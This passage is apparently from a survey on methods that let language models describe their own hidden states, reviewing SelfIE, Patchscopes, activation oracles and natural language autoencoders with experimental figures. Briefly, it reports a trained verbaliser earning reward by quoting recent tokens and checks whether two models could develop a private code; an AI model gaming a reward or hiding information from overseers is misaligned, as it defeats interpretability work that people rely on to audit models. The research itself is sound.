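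*ParaScopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) tries to reconstruct the whole paragraph that Llama-3.2-3B is about to write, using the model's hidden states at the preceding paragraph break. It uses states from many layers at that position, so it has more input than SelfIE. One method moves the states into an otherwise blank prompt and lets the model continue. The other trains a linear map from the states to a vector that a separate system can turn into text.

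| Source of the reconstruction | Same or related subject | Details shared, with some supporting facts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | 76% | 3% |
| States moved to a blank prompt | 43% | 15% |
| Blank prompt only | 4% | – |
| Full preceding text | 99% | 79% |

By an overall measure of similarity, both methods did about as well as showing the model the first five tokens of the next paragraph. They recovered that paragraph's subject much better than its details, as one would hope for in a summary. However, a state at the end of a passage has to help the model predict what follows, which may differ from summarising what came before.

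### Why the position matters

A hidden state can't reflect later text, so the state at "Marta" contains nothing of her story, and only the state at the final full stop can contain all of it. An experimenter who takes the state from the most important name in a passage may get a poor summary simply because the name comes early.

The hidden state at a later mention of a name reveals more about the passage. In TextWorld, Li and colleagues' probe on T5 recovered the whole situation in 58.6% of cases from the last mention of each object and in 51.5% from the first. A name's hidden state contains more about that person or thing than about the passage. In the Patchscopes example, the state comes from the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales", so a good description of it describes her. But a name's hidden state can also contain information about other things in the passage. When Li and colleagues had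 the probe work out the state of one TextWorld object from mentions of another, its accuracy hardly fell.

Names and other nouns turn out to be bad places to look for the preceding text. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, trained a decoder to rebuild everything before a token from that token's own states. It combined the states of all layers into a single vector *e* and passed that to a trainable copy of the model. They scored each token by how improbable the true text was for the decoder:

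$$C_i = -\log P\left(w_1, \dots, w_{i-1} \mid e_i\right)$$

A lower score means that more of the preceding text was recoverable. Across several sizes of OPT, Phi and Llama models, punctuation marks and words such as "the" had the lowest scores, and nouns had some of the highest. This may be because the state on a noun has to represent the noun itself, while a full stop has little meaning of its own, so its state has more room for the context.

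That would make a full stop the natural choice for SelfIE. However, the evidence only compares positions and doesn't measure how much a full stop contains. The decoder had states from every layer and a good deal of training, so it could extract more than SelfIE can and fill gaps with typical text.

A further problem with the final punctuation mark is that its hidden state already contains information about what comes next. Pochinkov and colleagues moved hidden states from successive positions around a paragraph break in Gemma-2-9B and compared the model's continuations with each of the two paragraphs. In one text, the first paragraph was about blockchain and the second about Mayan architecture. Before the break, the continuations had a similarity of about 0.5 to the blockchain paragraph and 0.1 to the architecture paragraph. At the break, these similarities were about 0.25 and 0.55. Across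 twenty pairs of topics, similarity to the second paragraph rose from 0.12 before the break to 0.48 at the break.

A state taken at the paragraph break might therefore yield a summary of a paragraph that the model hasn't written yet. These experiments let the model continue freely, which favours whatever the state implies about the next words, so the state may still have contained the blockchain material that a direct request could have drawn out. Using the state one token earlier, at the full stop, isn't always possible, because in Llama 3 a full stop and the paragraph break after it form a single token.

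If the source prompt includes the request for a summary, the state at its last token needs to support only the first word of the summary and perhaps the next few, because the model can still attend to the passage when generating the rest.

### Whether the model uses what a state contains

To test whether a model uses the information in a hidden state, an experimenter has to change the state and see whether the output changes accordingly. Li and colleagues did this with the beakers. They prepared two texts with the same opening description, one in which somebody emptied the first beaker and one in which somebody emptied the second. They then replaced the first text's states at the description of the second beaker with the corresponding states from the second text. Neither text described both beakers as empty, but after the replacement T5 wrote instructions consistent with both being empty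 75.4% of the time. Without the replacement, it did so 37.9% of the time for the first text and 29.1% for the second. T5 was therefore using these states, at least in a tiny world and after training on texts of this kind.

Results from the same period gave reason to doubt that this holds in general. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) notes that probes had found information about the state of the world in language models, but a test based on the models' own predictions suggested that they either didn't represent the situation properly or didn't use what they represented.

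Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, tested whether models use the hidden states at punctuation tokens. They trained GPT-2 Small, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model to answer questions about short lists of facts and rules with "true", "false" or "unknown", then set hidden states to zero in one layer at a time. They counted the states at full stops and question marks as necessary if zeroing only those made accuracy collapse, and as sufficient if accuracy held up when they zeroed the states of all other tokens. The punctuation states were both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's twelve layers, one of DeepSeek's twenty-four, and none of Gemma's.

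GPT-2's result is less favourable to SelfIE than it first appears. In its last five layers, the question mark was sufficient without the full stops. The model may have already computed the answer by the end of the question. In that case, the question mark's hidden state need only contain one of three labels, which is far less than the gist of the text.

A second experiment is more relevant to summaries. Chauhan and colleagues replaced the state at the full stop after "Dave is nice" with the state at the full stop after "Ben is purple", then asked whether Ben was purple. A yes answer means the full stop has carried the content of its sentence. In DeepSeek, the replacement produced the answer that fitted the new sentence about 60% of the time at layer 4 and only about 20% at most other layers. GPT-2 also peaked at layer 4. In Gemma, replacing the full stop made almost no difference at any layer.

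For SelfIE, this means a full stop that sums up its sentence in one model may contribute almost nothing in another, and the range of suitable layers may be narrow. Gemma answered 96% of the questions correctly before the interventions, so it must have carried the facts in some other way, probably spread over many positions. A model can summarise a passage well from such states even if no single state contains enough for a summary.

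## What models say about hidden states without training

Premise 3 is that a model can still read a hidden state after someone has moved it. The first experiments with SelfIE and Patchscopes found that untrained models often can, but later work has also found them producing nonsense. The results differ partly because the experimenters asked the models to say different amounts, and partly because they counted right answers differently.

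### A choice between two conditions

Chen and colleagues tested SelfIE on TextWorld games. They generated 12,900 samples, kept 3,400 for evaluation and used the other 9,500 to train probes for comparison. Each sample has some game text, an object, and two conditions, only one of which holds at the end of the text. In their example, the player is in a bedroom with a chest drawer, an antique trunk and a closed wooden door, and types a command to open the trunk. The object is the door, and the two conditions are "closed" and "open".

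In the first run, LLaMA-2-70B-Chat received an instruction to track the states closely because a question would come at the end, followed by the game text and the name of the object. The experimenters saved the hidden state at this last mention of the object, and repeated the test with states from different layers. In the second run, the model's partial reply included a promise to choose strictly between the two conditions, listed in random order, and ended with "I think the current state of [entity] is:". An answer counted as right if it contained the true condition.

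Between 60% and 80% of the answers were right, and deeper source layers did better. Chen and colleagues describe this as recovering 60% to 80% of the information about the object's condition, but a model that ignored the state and guessed would be right about half the time. Suppose the model either reads the condition from the state or tosses a coin. If it can read a share *r* of the states, its accuracy is

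$$a = r + \frac{1-r}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = 2a - 1$$

An accuracy of 60% then means that the model read 20% of the states, and an accuracy of 80% means that it read 60%.

The comparison with a probe sets a fairly low bar. The probe took the saved state *h* and the vector *c* that the model forms for a sentence such as "wooden door is closed", and scored how well the two fitted together:

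$$\text{score}(c) = c^{\top} W h$$

Training adjusted *W* until the true sentence scored higher than the false one. *W* has as many rows and columns as a hidden state has numbers. SelfIE matched a probe trained on 100 examples, which are too few to determine most of *W*. Chen and colleagues don't claim that SelfIE matched the probe trained on all 9,500.

The test made the state easy to read in other ways too. The prompt named the object and both possible answers, so the state had to supply only one detail. The state came from the end of the text, where the object was named, after an instruction to expect a question. In the printed example, the game text describes the door as closed, and nothing the player does changes that.

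Even so, accuracy above one half is evidence for premise 3, because information about the game could reach the answer only through a vector inserted at layer 3. It is also encouraging that accuracy did not fall as the source layer got deeper. A state from layer 70 is inserted much further from its original depth than a state from layer 10, so accuracy should have fallen if that distance caused most of the errors.

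Smaller models did worse, mainly because they more often failed to choose one of the two options. The 7B version of LLaMA-2-Chat failed to do so in 27.17% of cases, the 13B version in 17.68% and the 70B version in 3.84%. Once Chen and colleagues left these answers out, the three sizes had similar accuracy. They conclude that smaller models can also recover the information but are worse at following the instruction. This is plausible but not certain, because the model may have been unable to read the state in many of the discarded cases.

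### The free summaries

The proposal concerns summaries in the model's own words, and Chen and colleagues present such summaries only as examples. For a physics question about syrup, they read the descriptions as moving from "glittery" in the early layers to thickness and then to viscosity. For a question about an invented person called McQueen, the descriptions went from McDonald's and Scotland to a doctor called McLean, and ended with a researcher in psychiatry. The experimenters had no independent record of the model's reasoning to check these apparent steps of reasoning against. A prompt of 50 tokens has 4,000 hidden states in this model, so a handful of descriptions picked from them could support many different accounts of the model's reasoning.

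One of their editing experiments gives some indirect evidence for the free descriptions. They told the model to value humans above aliens, and it put humans first in all 100 test scenarios. They then adjusted the weights of layer 6 so that one chosen state would lead to another whose description was about equality. After two small updates, the model gave humans and aliens equal weight in 96% of the scenarios. When they chose the states at random, it did so in 1%.

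The descriptions were therefore good enough to help pick out states that mattered, which only requires a description to get the general subject right. An experimenter could perhaps have found a suitable state without a description, by taking one from a text about equality.

### What Patchscopes recovered

Ghandeharioun and colleagues first tested whether a state reveals the next token the model will predict. They took states from 2,000 passages, inserted each into the repetition prompt, and checked whether the model produced the same token as in the original run. They tried this on four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters. From layer 10 upwards, Patchscopes worked better in all four models than the logit lens and the tuned lens, a variant of the logit lens that first applies a trained linear map to the state. The advantage reached 98% in layers 18 to 22. In the first ten layers, Patchscopes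 did no better than the logit lens and slightly worse than the tuned lens.

The experimenters put each state back in at the layer it came from, so the result supports moving a state to another prompt but doesn't test moving it to another depth. Results were generally worse when they replaced the pattern of repeated tokens with padding and kept the state at its old position. Changing which random tokens made up the pattern had little effect.

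In the second test, the experimenters tried to extract facts from hidden states. Typically, they took the state of a token such as "States" in a sentence that mentioned the United States, put it in place of x in "The largest city in x", and looked for "New York City" in the next 20 tokens. They used GPT-J and kept only facts that it could already complete from ordinary text, which left 1,453 data points across 12 tasks. Patchscopes did significantly better than a trained probe on six tasks, significantly worse on one, and about equally well on the other five. It named a company's chief executive correctly 47.8% of the time, compared with 5.0% for the probe. For a fruit's outside colour, the figures were 71.0% and 35.5%. The probe was more accurate at naming an object's category, by 65.6% to 54.8%.

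The probe was at a disadvantage, because it can only give answers that appear in its training data, and six of the tasks had fewer than 40 data points. If most companies in a small sample have different chief executives, the right name will often be missing from the training set. GPT-J had already learned the names, so the hidden state only had to identify the company. The significance tests also treat the accuracy at each layer as a separate observation, but neighbouring layers hold very similar states of the same texts, so the tiny p-values overstate the evidence.

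Late-layer states gave worse answers here but better ones in TextWorld. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that late states have shifted towards predicting the next token, which makes other facts harder to extract. This could explain both trends. In an ordinary sentence about the United States, the next word is rarely "New York". The TextWorld prompt ended with the object's name, so the object's condition would be a natural continuation.

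A third test used 46 questions whose text never named the thing that the state had to convey, such as "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script". Vicuna 13B could answer each half separately but often failed to answer the full question. The experimenters took the state at the end of "the company that created Visual Basic Script" and inserted it at the end of "The current CEO of". This produced the right answer for 50% of the questions, compared with 19.57% for the plain question and 35.71% when the prompt told the model to think step by step.

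This works only if the state encodes Microsoft, or at least enough information for the later layers to infer it. Most of the successes came from inserting the state between layers 6 and 16, and inserting it at or below its source layer worked better on average. This is the best evidence from Patchscopes for SelfIE's practice of moving states to earlier layers, though it comes from only 46 questions.

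The descriptions come closest to summaries. Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the state at the end of "Alexander the Great" from successive layers of Pythia 12B and asked for a description of each. At layer 1, the model continued with "Britain: Country in the European Union", as if it had seen only the word "Great". At layers 2 to 4, it wrote about Wall Street and the crash of 1929, which the researchers connect with the Great Depression. At layer 5, it described an ancient Greek ruler. The researchers conclude that the state takes in more of the name with each layer, first "Great", then "the Great", then the full name.

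The names of other people and works showed a similar progression, but some intermediate descriptions fit it only if interpreted generously. For "Nineteen Eighty-Four", the description from layer 3 was "Lions: Chinese professional football club". The proposed explanation is that the state represented only "ighty-Four" at that point, which the model associated with the Cangzhou Mighty Lions.

For a broader measure, the experimenters compared descriptions of 400 subjects with Wikipedia's. In Vicuna, the overlap grew over the first five layers and then slowly declined. They attributed the decline to placeholder contamination. The overlap was much higher for the 200 most popular subjects than for the 200 least popular, as one would expect if much of the description comes from the model's memory.

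### Counting an answer from any layer

In the test on facts, Ghandeharioun and colleagues inserted each state at every layer in turn. They counted the state as read correctly if the answer appeared in any of the outputs:

$$\text{correct}(\ell) = 1 \iff \exists\, k : \text{the output with insertion layer } k \text{ contains the answer}$$

Here ℓ is the layer the state came from, and the published accuracy is the average over ℓ. GPT-J has 28 layers, so Patchscopes had 28 attempts for each attempt the probe had.

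If each attempt had a 5% chance of containing the answer by luck, and the attempts were independent, at least one would succeed with a probability of

$$1 - 0.95^{28} \approx 76\%$$

The real attempts must have overlapped a lot, because Patchscopes named a star's constellation correctly only 18.4% of the time. Still, the rule can turn occasional lucky answers into a respectable score. The test with 46 questions was even more generous, counting a correct answer from any combination of source layer and insertion layer. In a 40-layer model that allows 1,600 attempts, while the ordinary prompts had one each.

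The rule works for testing whether a state can yield a fact at all. It works less well for judging a method as a way to read unfamiliar states, because the user would have 28 outputs and no way to tell which was right. SelfIE avoids this problem by fixing the insertion layer in advance.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* directly checks the scoring rule. The experimenters shuffled people's tastes so that a name gave no clue to the answer. They then asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each question about these people 32 times, once for each of its layers, without giving it any hidden state. At least one of the 32 answers was correct in 19% of cases for the person's favourite sport and 19% for their favourite board game. Patchscopes scored 24% for sport and 27% for board game. Patchscopes and the model without hidden states both scored low on the other four questions,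 which have more possible answers.

The same paper gives results for a single insertion layer. The table shows them alongside the any-layer results for the same model and Ghandeharioun and colleagues' earlier results for GPT-J.

| Fact to recover | Probe, GPT-J | Any layer, GPT-J | Any layer, Llama-3.1-8B | One layer, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 17.7% | 51.0% | 31% | 11% |
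| Country a food comes from | 5.1% | 63.8% | 21% | 9% |
| Position an athlete plays | 75.9% | 72.2% | 41% | 8% |
| Sport an athlete plays | 53.8% | 46.3% | 73% | 16% |
| Company behind a product | 58.9% | 63.2% | 32% | 7% |
| Constellation of a star | 17.5% | 18.4% | 28% | 6% |

For Llama, the average falls from 38% to about 10%. The change in scoring rule may not explain the whole drop, because the source layer changed too. The any-layer figures are averages over source layers 1 to 15, whereas the single-layer figures use only states from layer 15, inserted at the bottom of the model. Another table in the paper gives an average of 12% for what seems to be the same single-layer set-up.

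When the experimenters ran the Llama jobs one after another instead of in parallel, the average rose from 38% to 49%, which makes all the any-layer figures look less exact. The model and the facts were the same, so the order shouldn't have mattered. The experimenters attribute the change to non-determinism and regard it as a weakness of Patchscopes. Whatever the cause, a ten-point difference between two methods means little if repeating the experiment can change the result by as much.

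### Reports of failure

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) give the bluntest negative report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They wanted to train a copy of a model to describe the model's hidden states. They took states from a middle-to-late layer, scaled them by a constant and put them in place of a token's embedding in a prompt asking for the contents in words. Before any training, the copy "outputs nonsensical explanations". They attribute this to the copy never having received a state from that layer in the position of an embedding.

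They give no score for this and didn't need one, since the nonsense mattered to them only because it made the later training unstable. They also don't treat it as refuting the earlier work. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that off-the-shelf models have "some capacity" to describe their own states, citing both SelfIE and Patchscopes, but that supervised training works substantially better.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* gives examples of such a failure. The source text was about the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin. Asked to complete "The official currency of x", with the state in place of x, the model wrote about the dirham of the United Arab Emirates. When asked about "the monetary unit of x", it answered with the peso, and for a third wording it gave the currency of the Dominican Republic. None of these answers is about New Zealand. They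 are all about money, but so were the questions, so the model could have produced them without reading anything from the state.

### What could explain the difference

The experiments differ in several respects at once.

| Experiment | Source layer | Insertion | Length of the vector | What the prompt supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfIE, TextWorld | various | layer 3 of 80 | unchanged | the object and both answers |
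| Patchscopes, facts | every layer | every layer | unchanged | the question |
| Patchscopes, descriptions | first ten layers | same as source | unchanged | three sample descriptions |
| Llama, one insertion layer | 15 of 32 | bottom of the model | unchanged | the question |
| Autoencoder before training | middle to late | embedding | fixed by a constant | a request to describe |

Both of the untrained set-ups that did badly took a state from the middle of the model or later and inserted it at the very bottom, where the layer-skipping experiments suggested the format differs most. The insertion layer is therefore an obvious possible explanation for the nonsense. But Chen and colleagues generally got better answers from inserting the state before layer 20 than after it, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues, who measured the success rate for every pair of layers, also found that late insertion did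 worse. The insertion layer can explain the nonsense only if a model becomes much better at reading states within its first few layers.

The length of the vector may matter more, as it did with SAE directions. Deep states are usually long compared with the vectors in the early layers, and SelfIE doesn't shorten them. The early layers' additions change the direction of a long vector only slightly, so it could reach the middle of the model largely intact. A state scaled down to the size of an embedding would change more on the way. This explanation is unconfirmed, since the nonsense report doesn't compare different lengths, but it would be easy to test.

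Experimenters have no common practice here. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, compare their trained models with untrained copies, and call this baseline "PatchScopes". Their procedure scales the state *v* to the length of the placeholder's own state *h* and adds it, after the second layer:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \cdot \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

This baseline adds the inserted state to the state of a placeholder, a question mark, at equal strength. The original Patchscopes method replaces the placeholder's state, so the baseline's score doesn't establish how well that method works. Karvonen and colleagues also mention an auditing tool that combines Patchscopes with steering, which adds a vector to a model's states to change its behaviour. The tool needs tuning for each task, and finding a good steering strength takes about 100 runs.

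An appendix to *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* tests the wording of the prompt more directly. It compares the original question for each of the six facts with four paraphrases, using only states from layer 15. The paraphrases lowered the accuracy of Patchscopes by 1.4 percentage points on average, but single-layer accuracy was only about 10% to begin with, so it had little room to fall. At worst, accuracy on the country a food comes from fell by 60% when "The birthplace of origin for x" became "The birthplace of x". Prompts that suggested a wrong answer lowered accuracy more, especially for a trained method tested alongside Patchscopes.

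The wording of a prompt can therefore turn a right answer into a wrong one, but it is less clear whether it could turn a coherent description into nonsense. However, the prompts used by Ghandeharioun and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues leave the model in the middle of a list or a reply, which a plain instruction does not.

Model size explains little. The three sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat performed alike once the stray answers were gone, and Pythia 6.9B did better than Pythia 12B in the test that compared descriptions with Wikipedia. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that the larger Pythia model may be geared more towards producing output than towards building a representation of its input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worked mainly with Claude models, which are far more capable than any model in the early experiments, so a lack of general ability probably doesn't explain the nonsense.

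The simplest explanation is that choosing between two answers is easier than composing a description. In TextWorld, the state only had to make one of two words slightly more probable than the other, which even a weak and distorted signal can do. In a free description, the model chooses every word from its whole vocabulary, and an early mistake affects the words that follow, as when "Great" led to Britain. The same state could therefore support 70% accuracy on a forced choice but produce a useless description.

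This would make the positive and negative reports compatible, but SelfIE's summaries would then have less support than the TextWorld result seems to give them. Given the state at the final full stop of the Marta passage, an untrained model might favour "pot" over "mat" more often than chance and still write a summary that doesn't match the passage.

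## Training a model to read hidden states

In ordinary use, a model never receives one of its own deep states in place of a word, so it has not been trained to describe one. Several research groups have fine-tuned models on hidden states paired with text, and these models describe states much better than untrained ones. How far this supports the reasoning behind SelfIE depends on what the training taught. If a model has learned to respond to every hidden state with a summary, its summaries are no longer evidence that its ability to summarise passages extends to hidden states without such training.

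### Questions with known answers

Nobody can look at a hidden state and write down what it contains, so correct descriptions to train on are hard to come by. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, avoided the problem by deciding in advance what the states ought to contain. They put an instruction, such as one to act like a pirate, in front of a user's message and ran the target model on both. A GPT model wrote questions and answers about the instruction. Pan and colleagues then inserted the target model's states into a second copy of it, the verbaliser, and fine-tuned this copy to give the right answers. If *H* stands for the inserted states, *q* for the question and *a* for the answer, the training minimises

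$$-\log p\left(a \mid q, H\right)$$

The inserted states can come from the user's message alone, which doesn't mention pirates. To answer correctly, the verbaliser then has to use information that attention carried from the instruction into those states, so identifying the word at each position is not enough.

However, the answers describe the instruction rather than the hidden states. If the target model encoded only half of the instruction, the verbaliser would still learn to report all of it. The conference abstract of *LatentQA* accordingly calls the data "pseudo-labeled".

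The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents LatentQA as a remedy for the main weakness of Patchscopes, which is that it gives a model inputs unlike any the model has processed before. But the survey lists how well the learned mapping generalises as an open problem. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce LatentQA from its released code and checkpoint. The problem probably lies more with the release than with the method, because Karvonen and colleagues trained working models on the same data.

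### Activation oracles

Karvonen and colleagues wanted one model that could answer many kinds of question about states from many places. Their activation oracle is a copy of the target model with a LoRA adapter, a set of small trainable matrices added to its weights. Its prompt gives the states' layer number, then one placeholder per state, then a question in ordinary words, such as whether a review is positive. After the oracle's second layer, the procedure adds each state to its placeholder's state, using the same formula as their untrained baseline. The formula scales the added vector to the length of the placeholder's state, so the oracle doesn't have to handle long vectors from deep layers and short ones from early layers. Karvonen and colleagues first tried replacing the placeholder's state, as Pan and colleagues had, but during training the placeholders' states grew enormously before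 the insertion layer, by a factor of 100,000 when that was the second layer.

The training data came to about a million examples, or 65 million tokens.

| Training data | Examples | What the oracle learns to do |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from LatentQA | 64,000 | describe the instruction the target model was following |
| Classification | 336,000 | answer yes or no, for example whether a statement is true or a text mentions London |
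| Context prediction | 600,000 | write the tokens that came before or after the given states |

Context prediction needs no labels, since any text supplies its own answers. Half of the examples provide a single state and the rest a run of neighbouring ones. The number of tokens to predict varies at random, up to 20 according to the paper's main text and up to 50 according to its appendix. These tokens never overlap with the ones the states came from. Given only the state at "pot", the oracle might have to write "Marta left the key under the blue". Many examples therefore train the oracle to recover earlier text from one vector, which is most of what summarising a hidden state requires.

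Training took 10 hours on one H100 graphics processor for Qwen3-8B. For Llama-3.3-70B it took 90 processor-hours on the larger H200.

Karvonen and colleagues added the data sets one at a time to see what each contributed. Across twelve combinations of model and test, the full mixture scored highest in ten and was within the margin of error in the other two. Because adding data sets also added examples, they ran another comparison on Qwen3-8B with the number of examples fixed at 400,000. They trained one oracle only on questions and classification, and another on a mixture of 60% context prediction and 40% questions and classification. The second oracle did better on most tests, even though it had only 160,000 question and classification examples. Training on the full million examples improved the results again.

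Practice at writing out neighbouring text made the oracle better at answering questions about states. This suggests that much of what the oracle learns in training is a general skill of extracting information from an inserted vector, which it can use to answer different requests. Narrow training was also less dependable. One oracle trained only on the LatentQA questions was tested on whether it could tell which gender a model assumed its user to have. It scored 91% at the best learning rate and 65% at the next best.

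Better training data may help only up to a point. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) trained oracles on text that the target model had written, improved the conversational data, supplied states from more layers and changed the insertion formula. They describe the gains in capability as "marginal", although the oracles became much more convenient to use.

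### From a state to words and back

An activation oracle can only learn from questions that somebody can answer from the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues remove this restriction by checking a description against the state itself. Their natural language autoencoder consists of two models. The verbaliser *V* turns a hidden state *h* into a text *z*, and the reconstructor *R* turns the text back into a vector. If the result is close to *h*, the text must have carried a good deal of the information in *h*. Training reduces the average squared error:

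$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(\cdot \mid h)} \left[\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

They report the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE, which compares this error with the error from always guessing the average state:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h} \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than that guess, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect. At 0.7, the remaining error is 30% of the guess's error. All states have length one in this calculation, so only their direction matters.

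The verbaliser is a complete copy of the target model and receives the state in place of a token's embedding. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one the state came from. Its prompt presents the description under the words "Summary of the following text" and stops where the summary would begin. A trained linear map with a fixed shift then turns the state at that point into the reconstruction. The reconstruction is therefore based on the state a model forms when it has read a description and is about to condense it, which is roughly SelfIE's procedure in reverse.

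The reconstructor can learn by ordinary gradient descent, since it has an input text and a target vector. The verbaliser can't, because it picks discrete words, and a small change in its weights doesn't change a word slightly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning. For each state, the verbaliser writes a group of descriptions, and each description *z* earns a reward according to how well the reconstructor does with it:

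$$r_j = -\lVert h - R(z_j) \rVert^2$$

In the open models, the algorithm is GRPO, which compares each reward with the others in its group. In its usual form, the comparison is

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

The update makes the words of a description more probable if *A* is positive and less probable if it is negative. A penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) repeated the procedure on Qwen3-8B with eight descriptions per group. They measured drift from the checkpoint at which reinforcement learning began, so what the verbaliser had learned before then continued to influence it.

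### The summaries at the start

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce descriptions that the verbaliser already writes, and before any training, those are nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with ordinary fine-tuning. They cut texts off at random points, save the state at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the shortened text. They then train the verbaliser to produce the summary from the state, and the reconstructor to produce the state from the summary.

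This phase alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The later phase takes much more compute. For Gemma-3-27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on sixteen H100s, or 576 GPU-hours.

Opus writes summaries only in a loose sense. It is prompted to describe the four or five features of the text that would most help a language model predict what comes next, and what the model must be "thinking about" where the text stops. If Marta's passage broke off after "Her brother found it on", the description might mention a simple story about a hidden key and say that a day of the week should follow. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this prompt "leads the witness", but they wanted the verbaliser to begin with something close to its eventual task.

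Opus never receives the hidden state, so these descriptions combine facts about the text with Opus's guesses about how another model interprets it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. They tried to limit these by using mostly ordinary prose instead of chats, but did not study them carefully. Some effects last, such as the summaries' characteristic layout of short paragraphs with headings, which the verbaliser keeps throughout reinforcement learning.

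The starting phase also seems to make the descriptions readable. In early experiments without it, some verbalisers ended up writing garbled text while their FVE kept rising. The reward requires only that the reconstructor can decode the text, not that the text makes sense. With the starting phase, paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the two models apparently don't develop a private code.

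A verbaliser can reach a high FVE without writing a good summary. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on the last twelve tokens of each source text, with no description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. A verbaliser that received the states of those twelve positions reached about 0.8. These figures come from one layer of Qwen3-8B and aren't directly comparable with those for the Claude models, but they show how much of a state's direction can be predicted from the most recent words. A verbaliser could therefore get a large part of its reward by quoting those words. Bazzani and Mossing's verbaliser quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens when it had all twelve states, and 2.8 when it had only one.

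Bazzani and Mossing also followed twelve training runs from the end of the starting phase through 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. Scores on all their tests of the descriptions rose sharply in the first hundred rounds, so the verbaliser learned something from the reward that it hadn't learned from the summaries. After that, some scores fell even though the reconstructions kept improving. One of the tests with falling scores checked whether the description of a state taken just before the answer to a mathematics problem named a plausible method of solving it. Such details may help the reconstructor less than other things the verbaliser could put in the same space.

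### Training the vector's path and leaving the model alone

Fine-tuning changes the model, so its success could mean that the model has acquired a new ability or that it has learned to accept an unfamiliar format. The small trained transformations of Pepper and colleagues, which leave the model itself unchanged, provide a way to separate these. The most economical version that works well is

$$f(h) = \alpha h + b$$

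where α is one number and *b* is one fixed vector. For an 8B Llama model, that makes 4,097 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million for an unrestricted linear map.

Such a function can learn very little about particular states. For any two of them,

$$f(h_1) - f(h_2) = \alpha\,(h_1 - h_2)$$

The shift cancels out of the difference between any two vectors, and α scales every difference equally. Neither can encode that one direction stands for backpropagation and another for Plato. If the model describes two vectors differently and correctly, it must be using its unchanged weights and differences that were already in the vectors.

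The loss figures given earlier do not show whether the fixed vector makes states easier to read or only steers the model toward a certain sort of description. A test on Wikipedia topics is more informative. Pepper and colleagues gave the model nearly 50,000 prompts of the form "Tell me about [topic]", saved the layer-19 state at the end of each prompt, and subtracted the average over all topics. They trained the function on some of these vectors and had the model describe the others. They then searched an index of topics for the entries most similar to each description.

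| Function applied to the vector | Trained on | Right topic ranked first | Right topic in first 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling only, untrained | – | 1.3% | 17.2% |
| αh + b | SAE directions | 8.7% | 44.6% |
| αh + b | topics | 79.4% | 97.9% |
| Unrestricted linear map | topics | 93.7% | 99.6% |

Every method had six attempts at different vector lengths, and only the best one counted. A fixed vector can't carry information about which topic is under study, so nearly all of the 79.4% must come from the inserted vector. The unmodified model could therefore read these vectors when a suitable shift was added to them.

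The 8.7% figure complicates this. The model and the form of the function were the same, but the training vectors were SAE directions with labels describing when each one is active. If a single shift simply translated layer 19 into the format of an embedding, it should have worked for topics too. Perhaps topic vectors and SAE directions need different shifts. The function trained on SAE directions may also have led the model to write the wrong kind of description, since Pepper and colleagues found that *b* influences the form of the answer. In that case, *b* is partly an instruction, which a well-chosen prompt might also provide.

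Some evidence from models not trained to read hidden states supports the same conclusion. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* describes an experiment that averaged the hidden states of a scientific paper and inserted the result into prompts for Qwen3-4B. When the prompt asked for the document's topic, the model replied that the document was empty. When the prompt only introduced a scientific abstract for the model to continue, the continuation reflected the paper's topic. The second prompt solved only part of the problem, because the signal was weak and 100 of 500 outputs collapsed into repetition.

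Pepper and colleagues also compared their functions with small activation oracles trained on the same data. On topics, the oracle ranked the right one first in 81.6% of cases and the unrestricted map in 82.9%, without the extra attempts. On SAE directions, they checked whether text written to fit a description activated the direction. It did 62.3% of the time for the oracle's descriptions and 59.2% for those from αh + b. Changing the model's weights brought almost no advantage on either task, as one would expect if the main obstacle was the format of the model's input.

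Larger models still need a trained map to interpret these vectors. In Qwen-2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, unadjusted vectors produced the right topic among the first hundred less than 2% of the time at every size. With a trained map, results improved steadily with size, and faster than the models' ability to describe the same topics from ordinary prompts.

These vectors are much easier to read than ordinary hidden states because each represents a single topic that the model is about to discuss, and subtracting the average removes whatever the prompts have in common. Pepper and colleagues also tested ordinary states, using 500 prompts such as "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of". The model answers "Athens" without mentioning Plato, so they looked for a description of one of its states that mentioned him. With the trained function, they found such a description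 for 91.0% of the prompts, compared with 56.4% without training.

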